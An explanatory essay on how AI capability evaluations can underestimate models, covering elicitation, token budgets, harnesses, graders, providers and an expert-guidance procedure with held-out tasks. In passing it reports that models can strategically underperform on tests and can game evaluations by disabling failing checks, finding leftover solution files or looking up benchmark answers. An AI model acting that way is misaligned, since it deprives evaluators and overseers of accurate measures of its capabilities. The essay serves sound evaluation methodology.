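# Do AI evaluations underestimate models when no expert writes the prompts?

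## What a capability test measures and what it means to underestimate a model

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, usually the share of tasks the model got right. Developers run these tests before a release, government institutes run them to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and academics run them to tell doctors or lawyers what the technology is good for. The same model can score very differently depending on how the evaluator prompts it, what tools it has and how long it can work, so a low score doesn't always show a limit of the model, though people tend to read it that way.

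In an invented example, an evaluator gives a language model a file of instrument readings from forty blood samples and asks for the concentration of a drug in each. The file also includes readings from standards, which are samples of known concentration. The model fits a straight calibration line through the standards, weighting them equally, and reads the forty answers off the line. Most of the low concentrations are wrong, so the model fails. A specialist reviews the attempt and adds a paragraph to the instructions, telling the model to divide each reading by that of the reference compound the laboratory adds to every sample, weight the line toward the low standards, and not report a value outside the range the standards cover. With the added paragraph, the model passes.

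It is unclear what the failing score measured. The arithmetic was sound both times. The model may not have known how people in this field calibrate, or it may well have known but not applied the practice to a request that never mentioned it. Most interesting tasks require several abilities at once, as *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) points out, so a single result is hard to interpret. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) addresses this by measuring the same task under different conditions. Its "natural capability" is the probability of success when the evaluator supplies nothing beforehand, and its "intrinsic capability" is the probability when the evaluator correctly supplies whatever the task depends on. It also measures the effect of false prerequisites, which can lower a model's performance below its unaided level, as bad advice from a specialist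 presumably could too. The laboratory's failing score measures natural capability, and the passing score is closer to a measure of intrinsic capability.

### The parts of a test

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take a language model to be its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together these compute a function from a list of tokens to a score for every possible next token. A token is the basic unit of text for such a model, often but not always a word or a meaningful part of one (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*). Harding and Sharadin count everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that picks the next token from the scores.

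The background conditions include the prompt and the harness. The prompt is the text the evaluator gives the model. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it can take into account at one time) and runs its steps. A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including messages, tool calls, outputs and, where available, the model's reasoning. The default setup is the prompt, tools, limits and grading that a test uses before anyone adapts them to the model or the field.

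The specialist read a transcript and changed the prompt, but the model, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, was the same object in both runs. It would be odd to say that the new prompt made the model more capable, and about as odd to say that the model could not do the task before the change but could afterwards.

What the specialist did is called elicitation, which means work done after training to bring out a model's best performance on a task. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes such experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, so that evaluators understand its capability profile. It lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping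 the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from a group of ten members that includes the UK, the US and the EU, adopts nearly the same definition. It adds that elicitation need only aim at the level that matters for what the evaluator set out to measure, not at the upper bound. The phrase "unlock or enhance" blurs the difference between drawing out an ability and adding one, which is a problem when a specialist has written down how to do the task.

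Expert guidance is elicitation by someone who knows the field, in the form of instructions, procedures or hints, often written after that person has reviewed the model's failures. Telling a model to act as an expert does not count, because a prompt such as "You are a senior analytical chemist" contains no information about chemistry.

### Capability within a budget

Harding and Sharadin borrow a distinction from the philosophy of abilities between general claims, such as "Jian can hit a home run", and claims about a particular occasion, such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". Most claims about what a model can do are general, but a test only records what happens on particular occasions. To connect the two, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they devote much of their effort to defining "tried" precisely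 for something that may not be an agent. A cruder approach, in which the evaluator tries instead of the model, is good enough for interpreting test results.

Take a model m, a set of tasks T and a budget B, where the budget covers money, computing and people's time, including the specialist's. Write p(m, s, T) for the expected success rate of the model on those tasks under a setup s. Then:

capability(m, T, B) = the highest p(m, s, T) over all setups s that cost at most B

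The definition has to exclude setups that contain the answers to the scored tasks, because otherwise every model would count as capable of every task once it was given the answers.

If the default setup is within the budget, its expected score is a lower bound on the model's capability, because capability is the highest expected score among all setups within the budget. The same is true of any other setup within the budget, however carefully it was designed. The elicitation gap is the capability minus the default's expected score. Nobody can search every setup within the budget, so researchers compare the default with the best setup they found, using the same tasks for both, and the true gap may be larger than the one they report.

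The word "expected" matters because an observed score can exceed the capability by luck, and trying many setups to find a good one makes this more likely. Suppose twenty different prompts each give a model a 50 percent chance on each of ten tasks. Any one prompt has about a 5.5 percent chance of scoring 8 or better, but if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about two in three. An evaluator who keeps that prompt and reports 80 percent has not found a better prompt, since its expected score is still 50 percent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about this kind of overfitting when it tells evaluators to adjust a setup on different tasks from the ones they report.

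A model's capability also depends on the budget, B. Suppose only two setups exist. The default costs $50 and yields a score of 30 percent. A setup with a specialist's guidance costs $2,000, mostly for her time, and yields 70 percent. On a budget of $500, the capability is 30 percent and the elicitation gap is zero. On $5,000, the capability is 70 percent and the gap is 40 points. The model is the same in both cases, so its capability is undefined until B is specified. Setting no limit on B doesn't solve this, because an unlimited budget pays for a procedure so detailed that the model only has to follow it, and the score then mostly reflects the procedure. The budget can also change which of two models ranks higher. A rival model that scores 40 percent by default and 45 percent with the same guidance is ahead at $500 and well behind at $5,000.

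Limits on computing budgets already have a similar effect. Standard tests cap how much compute an agent (a model that works through a task in steps, with tools) can use. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising these caps changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve, and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to advance.

Evaluators underestimate a model when they report its score from one setup as its capability, even though a better setup was possible within the stated budget. A low score from the default setup is not an underestimate if they wanted to know how well the model does for people who type a plain request and accept the result.

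Other definitions would classify the laboratory case differently. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a model's "stable performance pattern across structured evaluation conditions", so a pass that depends on one paragraph might be weak evidence of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a chance of success high enough to solve a problem reliably within a finite compute budget, and assigns problems with a success probability below about 2.3 percent to a "null set" that is effectively out of reach. Both definitions seem reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a model. But underestimation depends on how the setup someone used compares with a better one they had the resources to use, so its definition has to refer to setups.

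These rival measures show differences in reliability that a pass rate alone hides. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a constructed example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. If the model solves six tasks every time and the other four never, its pass rate is 60 percent, and so are its "floor" (the share of tasks it solves on every attempt) and its "ceiling" (the share it solves at least once). If it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, the floor is zero and the ceiling is 90 percent, but the pass rate could still be 60 percent. The same gain in pass rate can therefore come from guidance that makes a model more reliable or from guidance that lets it solve new tasks.

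*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of offensive AI, calls a provider's evaluation "a lower bound, not an upper bound". It asks providers to publish the evaluation with its elicitation conditions, because others may get more out of the model and because models can strategically underperform on the tests meant to characterise them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, go further and argue that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. That seems right for a low score but a bit strong for a high one, because a model that genuinely passes under some setup has shown that it can pass.

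### Why a pass counts for more than a failure

If capability means the best a model can do under any setup, a genuine pass shows that a working setup exists, while a failure shows only that one setup didn't work, and nobody can try them all. Bowman (2023) argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that failure in some setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill or knowledge, because the model often succeeds, and often consistently, once the request is reworded. His clearest example is the instruction to "think step by step", which let models do well on whole categories of math and reasoning problems that they would otherwise fail. GPT-3 had been in broad public use for several months before anyone discovered that it could work this way. Current reasoning models do this unprompted, but Bowman's argument doesn't depend on the example.

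A pass is much stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure when the evaluator has left a lot of elicitation undone, but the gap narrows as elicitation improves. Suppose that under the default setup a capable model passes 30 percent of the time and an incapable one passes 2 percent of the time by luck. A pass is then fifteen times as likely from the capable model, while a failure is only 1.4 times as likely from the incapable one (98 percent against 70), so a failure is weak evidence. If a specialist improves the setup until capable models pass 95 percent of the time, while incapable models still pass 2 percent, a failure becomes about twenty times as likely from the incapable model. That is substantial evidence, though a firm bound on what the model can do still takes some statistics. Bowman held that "positive results on well-designed measures are much more reliable than negative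 results", but he still took some failures seriously. Where researchers had made good-faith attempts to get good behaviour, as with the handling of negation, he thought the weaknesses looked systematic.

A pass can also mislead, and the 2 percent allowed for luck is often too low. A model that solves a task one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in twenty attempts, and a demonstration can show only the successful attempt. As Bowman noted, models can also memorise an answer or a solution strategy from their training data without the reasoning that would make it work elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists further ways that models with tools can pass, including searching for a benchmark's answers online, disabling a failing check, and finding solution files left in the test environment. If models without the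 ability pass 30 percent of the time in ways like these, a pass under the default setup in the example above is no evidence that a model has the ability.

### Where the figure of 5 to 20 times comes from

UK AISI says the gains from elicitation are comparable to increasing training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, "between five and twenty times". It attributes this figure to "research" without naming a study. The source is very probably *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a December 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, which contains matching numbers.

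Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for comparing gains on different benchmarks. They take a model trained with compute C, add an enhancement, and measure its score. Then they estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would have needed to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned (trained further on a modest amount of data) to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and math, and GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks is above 20. The tools did not significantly improve translation.

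Most of the techniques in the survey gained more than 5 times, and some gained more than 20. These figures are thresholds, not the ends of a range, and many of the individual estimates are only lower bounds. The highest entry in the summary table is above 3,900, for the training that turned GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT, but Davidson and colleagues call the measure behind it overly optimistic. Some techniques had no effect on some benchmarks.

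The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had some incentive to pick flattering benchmarks. The models are GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries. The estimated ratio for step-by-step prompting was about 9 on two math benchmarks with PaLM, and lower with data from newer models. A high ratio can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark. Several of the big gains need fine-tuning, which changes the parameters, so on Harding and Sharadin's definition the enhanced system is a different model. These limitations don't undermine Davidson and colleagues' advice to treat a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and to trigger protective measures early, because that advice depends more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

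The figure is not much help to the specialist in the laboratory, because none of the techniques in the survey isolates what a domain expert's advice adds. The survey covers tools, prompting methods, programs that structure a model's steps, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and data for fine-tuning. The technique most similar to her paragraph is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the task. Its gain ranged from about 2 on two benchmarks to more than 26 on a third.

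## How ordinary test setups lower scores before any domain knowledge is involved

An engineer who had never seen a drug assay could still suggest reasons why the model in the laboratory example failed. The run may have hit a token limit. The harness may have dropped the first readings from the context, or the grader may have accepted only "12.0" when the model wrote "12". The company hosting the model may have cut the answer off halfway. These faults have nothing to do with calibration, and they need to be fixed before a specialist adds her paragraph. An evaluator who makes both changes at once will probably credit the paragraph with the whole gain.

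### Too few tokens

Caps on an agent's tokens, steps, minutes or dollars keep tests affordable and their results comparable, but a run that reaches a cap without an answer usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much token caps lower scores. Most of the team works at UK AISI, and "inference compute" is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. The team ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The caps cover both what a model reads and what it writes, and text counts again each time the model rereads it. When the context filled up, the harness replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model (compaction). A model could submit up to 999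 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it learned after each answer whether it was right. The table shows the average gain in score when the token budget rises from what published evaluations typically use (the top of the range, where they differ) to the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Content | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | jobs on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
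| SWE-Bench Pro | changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard set) | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains look negligible in the paper because it measures them from the largest token budgets in common use. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same work, measures from 1 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25 percent on software tasks. Stopping at 1 million tokens therefore lowers scores considerably, while a limit of 16 million has almost no effect.

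The other two large gains are harder to interpret. The FrontierMath sample has only twelve problems, so its gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and it varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. The scoring credited an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, and counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra guesses, which are less useful to a user who has no answer key.

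The cyber results come from earlier UK AISI tests with similar rules. One set contains 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system or a piece of code to find a hidden string. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8 percent of the tasks, and each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. That is cheap for one run, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

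A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of scatter (the fitted exponent is between 0.7 and 1.0, where 1 means exact proportion). The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises that estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

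HealthBench is the exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the cap more than 600-fold added 0.3 points. AISI argues that extra compute helps when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and that a model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and say the plateau may come from missing knowledge, the model that did the grading, or their harness. They also found that models often reached a better answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The share of attempts scoring above the median rose by 14 points from the first submission to the best one, so the models could sometimes write the better answer but not identify it.

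A transcript usually makes a token shortage obvious, because the run stops in the middle of the work. McFadyen and colleagues also ended a run when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, which is a different kind of failure. Their counts for runs with feedback imply that about 39 percent of failed runs on TerminalBench ran out of tokens even with a limit of 10 million, compared with 14 percent on FrontierMath, 8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. People who see only the published score can't tell how many runs ran out of tokens, and often they don't know the limit either. Of the 61 sources they surveyed, 42 didn't state a token limit and 57 didn't state a limit on steps.

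### A harness that doesn't suit the model

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and the project's own tests check whether it works. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the harness moved the score of GPT-5 by up to 11 points and of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

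Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that some models often couldn't call the tools in Epoch's harness at all, which ended the run. In a transcript, this appears as failed tool calls before the model has done any real work on the bug. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33 percent in their setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent with a different harness. That gap of nearly 25 points is hard to explain solely by DeepSeek's incentive to choose a harness that favors its model.

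It is less clear which models a poor harness hurts most. Epoch AI says it hurts weaker models most, but *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, scored 62.2, 64.6 and 68.3 percent on three harnesses, while the weaker MiniMax-M2.7 stayed between 56 and 58 percent. The researchers conclude that elaborate harnesses can hold a strong model back. However, Opus's highest and lowest scores differ by only five tasks, which could easily be chance.

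The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which puzzled the company because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the transcripts, the model thought for a long time before each action but made little progress between actions. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI then changed the harness to keep the reasoning and compact the history instead of deleting the oldest moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3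 to 38.3 percent with about a sixth of the output tokens, although the model was still told nothing about them in advance.

The same issue came up again in September 2026 with a better model, GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI launched it, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. Testing with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

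The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, but this doesn't explain the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 98.6 percent on the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 percent. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent on the adapter. On the Standard harness, raising the setting from "low" to the maximum increased the score from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, and some of the extra reasoning presumably went into reconstructing information the harness had discarded. If so, a bigger compute budget can partly hide the effect of a bad harness, and the separate effects in this section can't simply be added up.

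People disagree about which score counts. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9 percent as reaching the benchmark's ceiling, and the company had argued in July that evaluators should use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize compares companies using the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It does not claim that Astra is one, and it will publish both results with labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects mainly to comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, a comparison that spread widely and appeared in TNW's own coverage. Those scores come from different harnesses, and on the same harness Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8.

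TNW is right about the comparison between models, but 99.9 percent is the better measure of what Astra can do within a budget. The adapter run cost less and, as TNW notes, relies on documented features that any developer can use. Someone who read 62.7 percent as Astra's limit would have underestimated it by 37 points. Customising a harness for each model risks overfitting, as Epoch AI warns, but keeping a model's reasoning and summarising a long history are not specific to puzzle games.

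### Graders that reject correct answers

A grader can fail a correct answer because of its wording or format. Wang and colleagues scored their research tasks with scripts instead of a language model so that results would be reproducible. The scripts rely heavily on matching text patterns, which Wang and colleagues admit made the evaluation less robust. A task also counts as solved only if the work meets every required condition. Under rules like these, an agent can find the right flaw in a paper and still score zero because it left out a heading or used different words from the ones the script searches for.

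Small grading errors compound when an answer has to pass every check. Suppose a task has five checks, and each accepts a correct answer 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A model that is always right would then score about 77 percent (0.95 to the fifth power), the same as a model that is wrong about 23 percent of the time but graded without error.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain took the five best entries on SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard and found 85 of the 500 problems that none of them had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, because the description was unclear or the tests required something it didn't mention. In one case, the bug report suggests a type of warning that the official fix doesn't use, so a model that follows the report may fail. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of all the problems were invalid, judging strictly to get an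 upper bound. But people are likely to cite the unsolved problems as beyond the models' reach, and about a third of those they examined were invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

Finding such a fault requires reading the final answer next to the check that rejected it, which takes minutes if the grader records which check failed. Repairing the grader won't always raise the score, because graders also pass work they shouldn't. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's scores, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human fixes that had actually been accepted. They rejected some of the AI fixes over code quality, so wrong answers don't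 account for the whole gap.

Grading is also where engineers begin to need experts' help. Anyone can see that a missing heading shouldn't fail a report, but it takes a physician to judge whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing.

### Faults between the evaluator and the model

Most evaluators don't run large models themselves but send requests over the internet to a provider. An open model, whose parameters anyone can download, may have a dozen providers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, changing only the provider, and every model's score varied. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. Newer models, which evaluators most want to test, fared worse than established ones.

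Epoch calls the provider the biggest source of variance in evaluation results. In this experiment, though, it retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, while for its published scores it normally makes sure that no errors remain. The differences are therefore larger than a careful evaluator would see, and probably close to what someone who didn't check for errors would see. The interface that software uses to reach the provider can matter too. Epoch cites a 23-point difference on the tau-bench benchmark that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported between its own interface and the standard one, and a difference of up to 3 percent that OpenAI reported on SWE-bench Verified. Both companies have an interest in getting people to use their own interfaces. For comparison, when Epoch varied the prompt and the randomness setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss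 on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a difference that could be noise with so few questions.

Many of these faults are easy to see in a transcript, where the answer is blank or breaks off mid-sentence. Others can be detected only by comparing runs. For example, requests for gpt-oss that went to Amazon's service through an intermediary lost the setting that controls how much the model reasons. Each transcript would have looked normal, but the model did equally well at all three reasoning levels.

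A more general way to check a test setup is to reproduce a known score first. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where it reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 to test its own setup. This catches faults that the developer's setup doesn't share. It doesn't help with new tests in specialised fields, where expert guidance matters most, because nobody has published a score to reproduce.

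### The failures that remain

Some runs still fail when the model has tokens left, working tools, a usable record of its own work and a fair grader. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, 46 percent of the runs with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam and 30 percent of those on FrontierMath ended because the model kept repeating an answer after learning that it was wrong. More tokens probably wouldn't have helped many of these runs. The model may have lacked a fact or chosen the wrong method at the start, and someone who knows the field is more likely than an engineer to be able to tell which. The HealthBench plateau may be another example of this kind of failure, if the grading isn't at fault.

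Other failures look like successes until a specialist reads the output. In one task by Wang and colleagues, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, recognisable because all the reported results end in the same digits. Almost every combination of model and harness missed this and criticised smaller problems. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed it in one harness but missed it in another, so it could detect the pattern at least some of the time. The instructions told the agent to give a low score for any serious problem, but that didn't help agents that hadn't noticed the fabrication. An experienced reviewer could add "check the last digits of the reported results" to the prompt, although for this task that would nearly give away the answer.

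## How experts turn a model's failures into guidance

Advice such as "check the last digits of the reported results" has to help with manuscripts that the reviewer who wrote it has never seen. A procedure for turning failures into guidance therefore starts by dividing the tasks. Experts and engineers use the development tasks to write and revise the guidance, and they keep the held-out tasks unseen until they measure its effect. The steps are:

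1. Divide the tasks at random before anyone reads a transcript. Tasks that share material, such as ten questions about one batch of samples, belong on the same side of the split, because a hint about the batch would help with all ten.
2. Run the model on the development tasks with the default setup.
3. Have people who know the field read the failed transcripts alongside the correct answers and the checks that rejected the model's answers. They should read a few passes too, since a model can reach the right number by a bad method.
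4. Sort the failures by cause. Faults in the grading, tools or limits go to an engineer, and the experts explain what they can of the rest.
5. Write guidance for the class of task. Each sentence should help a newcomer to the field with a task that the sentence's author has never seen.
6. Run the development tasks again with the guidance, read the new failures and revise.
7. Stop by a rule fixed in advance, for instance after three rounds or forty hours of the experts' time.
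8. Run the default setup and the final setup on the held-out tasks, once, and report the difference.

The stopping rule keeps an evaluator from ending the work after a lucky round. It also quantifies the experts' share of the budget. In the last step, "once" means nobody revises the guidance after seeing the held-out results, though the model may make several attempts at each task. The held-out score is the result to report, rather than the development score, because repeated revision fits the guidance to the development tasks.

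Reading transcripts takes the most work. A single transcript can run to dozens of pages, and a round of testing can produce thousands of transcripts, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. But the score can't replace the reading. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would improve the results.

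### What an expert notices

An engineer who reads a transcript from the drug assay can check that the code ran, that the model followed its instructions and that the reported concentrations match the program's output. A run that fits an unweighted calibration line passes all three checks, but a chemist sees at once that her colleagues would not fit the line that way. The instructions never mentioned weighting, perhaps because whoever wrote them thought it too obvious.

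The chemist may also notice a suspicious number halfway through the transcript. The laboratory prepared one of its standards at a concentration of 2.0, but the model's calibration line gives 3.4. The model printed the figure and continued without crashing, but the low results that follow are probably wrong. She can tell the model to compare every standard with its known value before it calculates anything else.

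In another run, the model deletes standards one at a time until the remaining points lie close to the line. The fit improves with each deletion, so an engineer might approve, but the chemist would object because the scattered points were evidence that something had gone wrong with the batch.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) compares the problems that scientists and a developer notice in a model's answers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about papers they had published, and Mixtral, an open model, answered them from the text of the papers. The scientists commented on each answer, and then they and a developer who specialises in language technology labelled the problems. Of the 49 different labels the team ended up with, 20 had been used by both sides, 14 only by the developer, and 15 only by the scientists.

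One question was about the first trials of a microphone array. The developer labelled the answer "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist also saw a problem with the chronology, because the answer left out the main early test, from which the team had learned the most. The developer's labels would lead to guidance like "Give more detail", which any engineer could write and which might only make the answer longer. The scientist's point would lead to "Establish which tests came first, and what each one changed", which tells the model what to look for.

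In another answer, the model read "BVI noise" as noise from a "Boundary Value Problem", but in aeroacoustics BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction. The model then discussed the wrong type of sound source, and its explanation was consistent enough that a non-expert might have believed it. A one-line glossary would prevent this error in every task that uses the term.

The count of 15 against 14 doesn't show who notices more errors, because some of the scientists' labels were words such as "accurate" and "complete", which don't describe errors. The developer was also labelling the scientists' comments, so a developer working alone might have missed more than the comparison suggests. Mixtral is far behind current models, which may no longer make these mistakes.

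Experts also miss errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten more scientists to assess answers about their own papers. Without help, only one noticed made-up citation details, and only because the scientist's own name was wrong. At least five found such errors once they had a list of questions to guide them. A script can check whether a cited page or table exists, so it makes sense for the engineer to handle that and for the expert to focus on problems only she can see.

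Experts have limited time and patience. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. One of the researchers worked with the team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, while teaching consultants helped it write criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks. They found it hard to write criteria because they knew little about AI, and some worried that their knowledge would end up in training data. This was a single team, but anyone who has asked a busy specialist to read transcripts has probably seen similar problems. It may work better for the expert to explain what went wrong and how she could tell, and for an engineer to turn her explanation into instructions that the expert can check.

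### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator has 100 assay tasks like the one with forty blood samples. The evaluator draws 40 at random for development and holds out the other 60. With the default setup, the model passes 12 of the 40. Two chemists read the 28 failed transcripts, nearly 700 pages in total, and sort them by cause. An engineer repairs the grader, and the chemists write a page of guidance that mentions no particular drug, batch or concentration. They stop after three rounds, the limit they agreed on at the start.

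| Cause of failure | Failed tasks | Typical case | Response | Now pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading or format fault | 6 | The grader wants "12.0" and the model wrote "12" | Repair the grader | 5 |
| Missing convention | 9 | An unweighted calibration line | State the convention | 6 |
| Wrong strategy | 5 | Deleting standards until the line fits | Set out the order of work | 2 |
| Unexplained | 8 | Wrong results with no visible error in the method | None | 0 |

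Thirteen of the failed tasks now pass. One task that used to pass now fails, because the chemists told the model not to report values outside the range of the standards, and it withholds a value just inside that range. The development score therefore rises from 12 to 24 of 40, a gain of 30 percentage points.

The chemists should not assign the eight unexplained failures to whichever cause seems closest. If they call these failures "wrong strategy", they will write instructions for a problem they haven't found, and later readers will think someone has diagnosed the failures.

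On the 60 held-out tasks, the default setup passes 18 (30 percent) and the final setup passes 30 (50 percent), so the gap to report is 20 points. The 30-point gain comes from tasks that the chemists had read, and they kept revising their page until the model did better on them.

The 20 points are also uncertain. Both setups ran on the same 60 tasks, so the uncertainty depends on how many tasks changed from fail to pass (b) and from pass to fail (c). With n tasks, the standard error of the gain is approximately:

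√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 14 tasks changed to a pass and 2 to a fail, the standard error is about 6 points, and a 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. Since that includes 30 points, the evaluator can't be sure that the guidance works any better on the development tasks than on new ones. The held-out figure is still the one to report, because nobody tuned anything to the held-out tasks.

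Part of the gap comes from the repaired grader in the final setup, and that repair needed no chemistry. To separate the effect of the repairs from that of the chemists' guidance, the evaluator can score the held-out tasks in a third condition, with the repairs but without the page of guidance. If the model passes 24 of 60 that way, the repairs account for 10 points of the gap and the guidance for the other 10. Running this third condition takes no more of the experts' time.

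### What the official guides ask for

In its July 2026 best-practice guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to split their tasks into three sets and record how they allocated them. Two to five tasks go into an exploratory set for trying things by hand, 70 to 80 percent into a tuning set, and 20 to 30 percent into an evaluation set that nobody looks at during tuning.

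The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. In the assay example, if the evaluator had held out only 25 tasks, the same 20-point gain would have an interval from about 1 to 39 points, which would support little more than the claim that the guidance probably helps. Experts can read only a limited number of transcripts, so a large development set may be of little use to them.

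For every revision, the network wants a record of what the evaluators changed, why they changed it and how the results changed. The record should also include the settings they tried and discarded, so that outsiders can judge whether the final setup was a fair test. In the assay example, it would show which revision made the model fail a task it used to pass. It would also show how many versions of their page the chemists tried, which readers need to know to judge how much of the development score might be luck.

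The network asks evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs, and to sort the failures into categories they can track across runs. If a language model does some of the sorting, they should check its labels against human labels on a sample. The guide also describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that the team documents, reviews and approves its experiments, along with a draft of the report, before it starts work with the model it will test. A stopping rule is an obvious thing to include.

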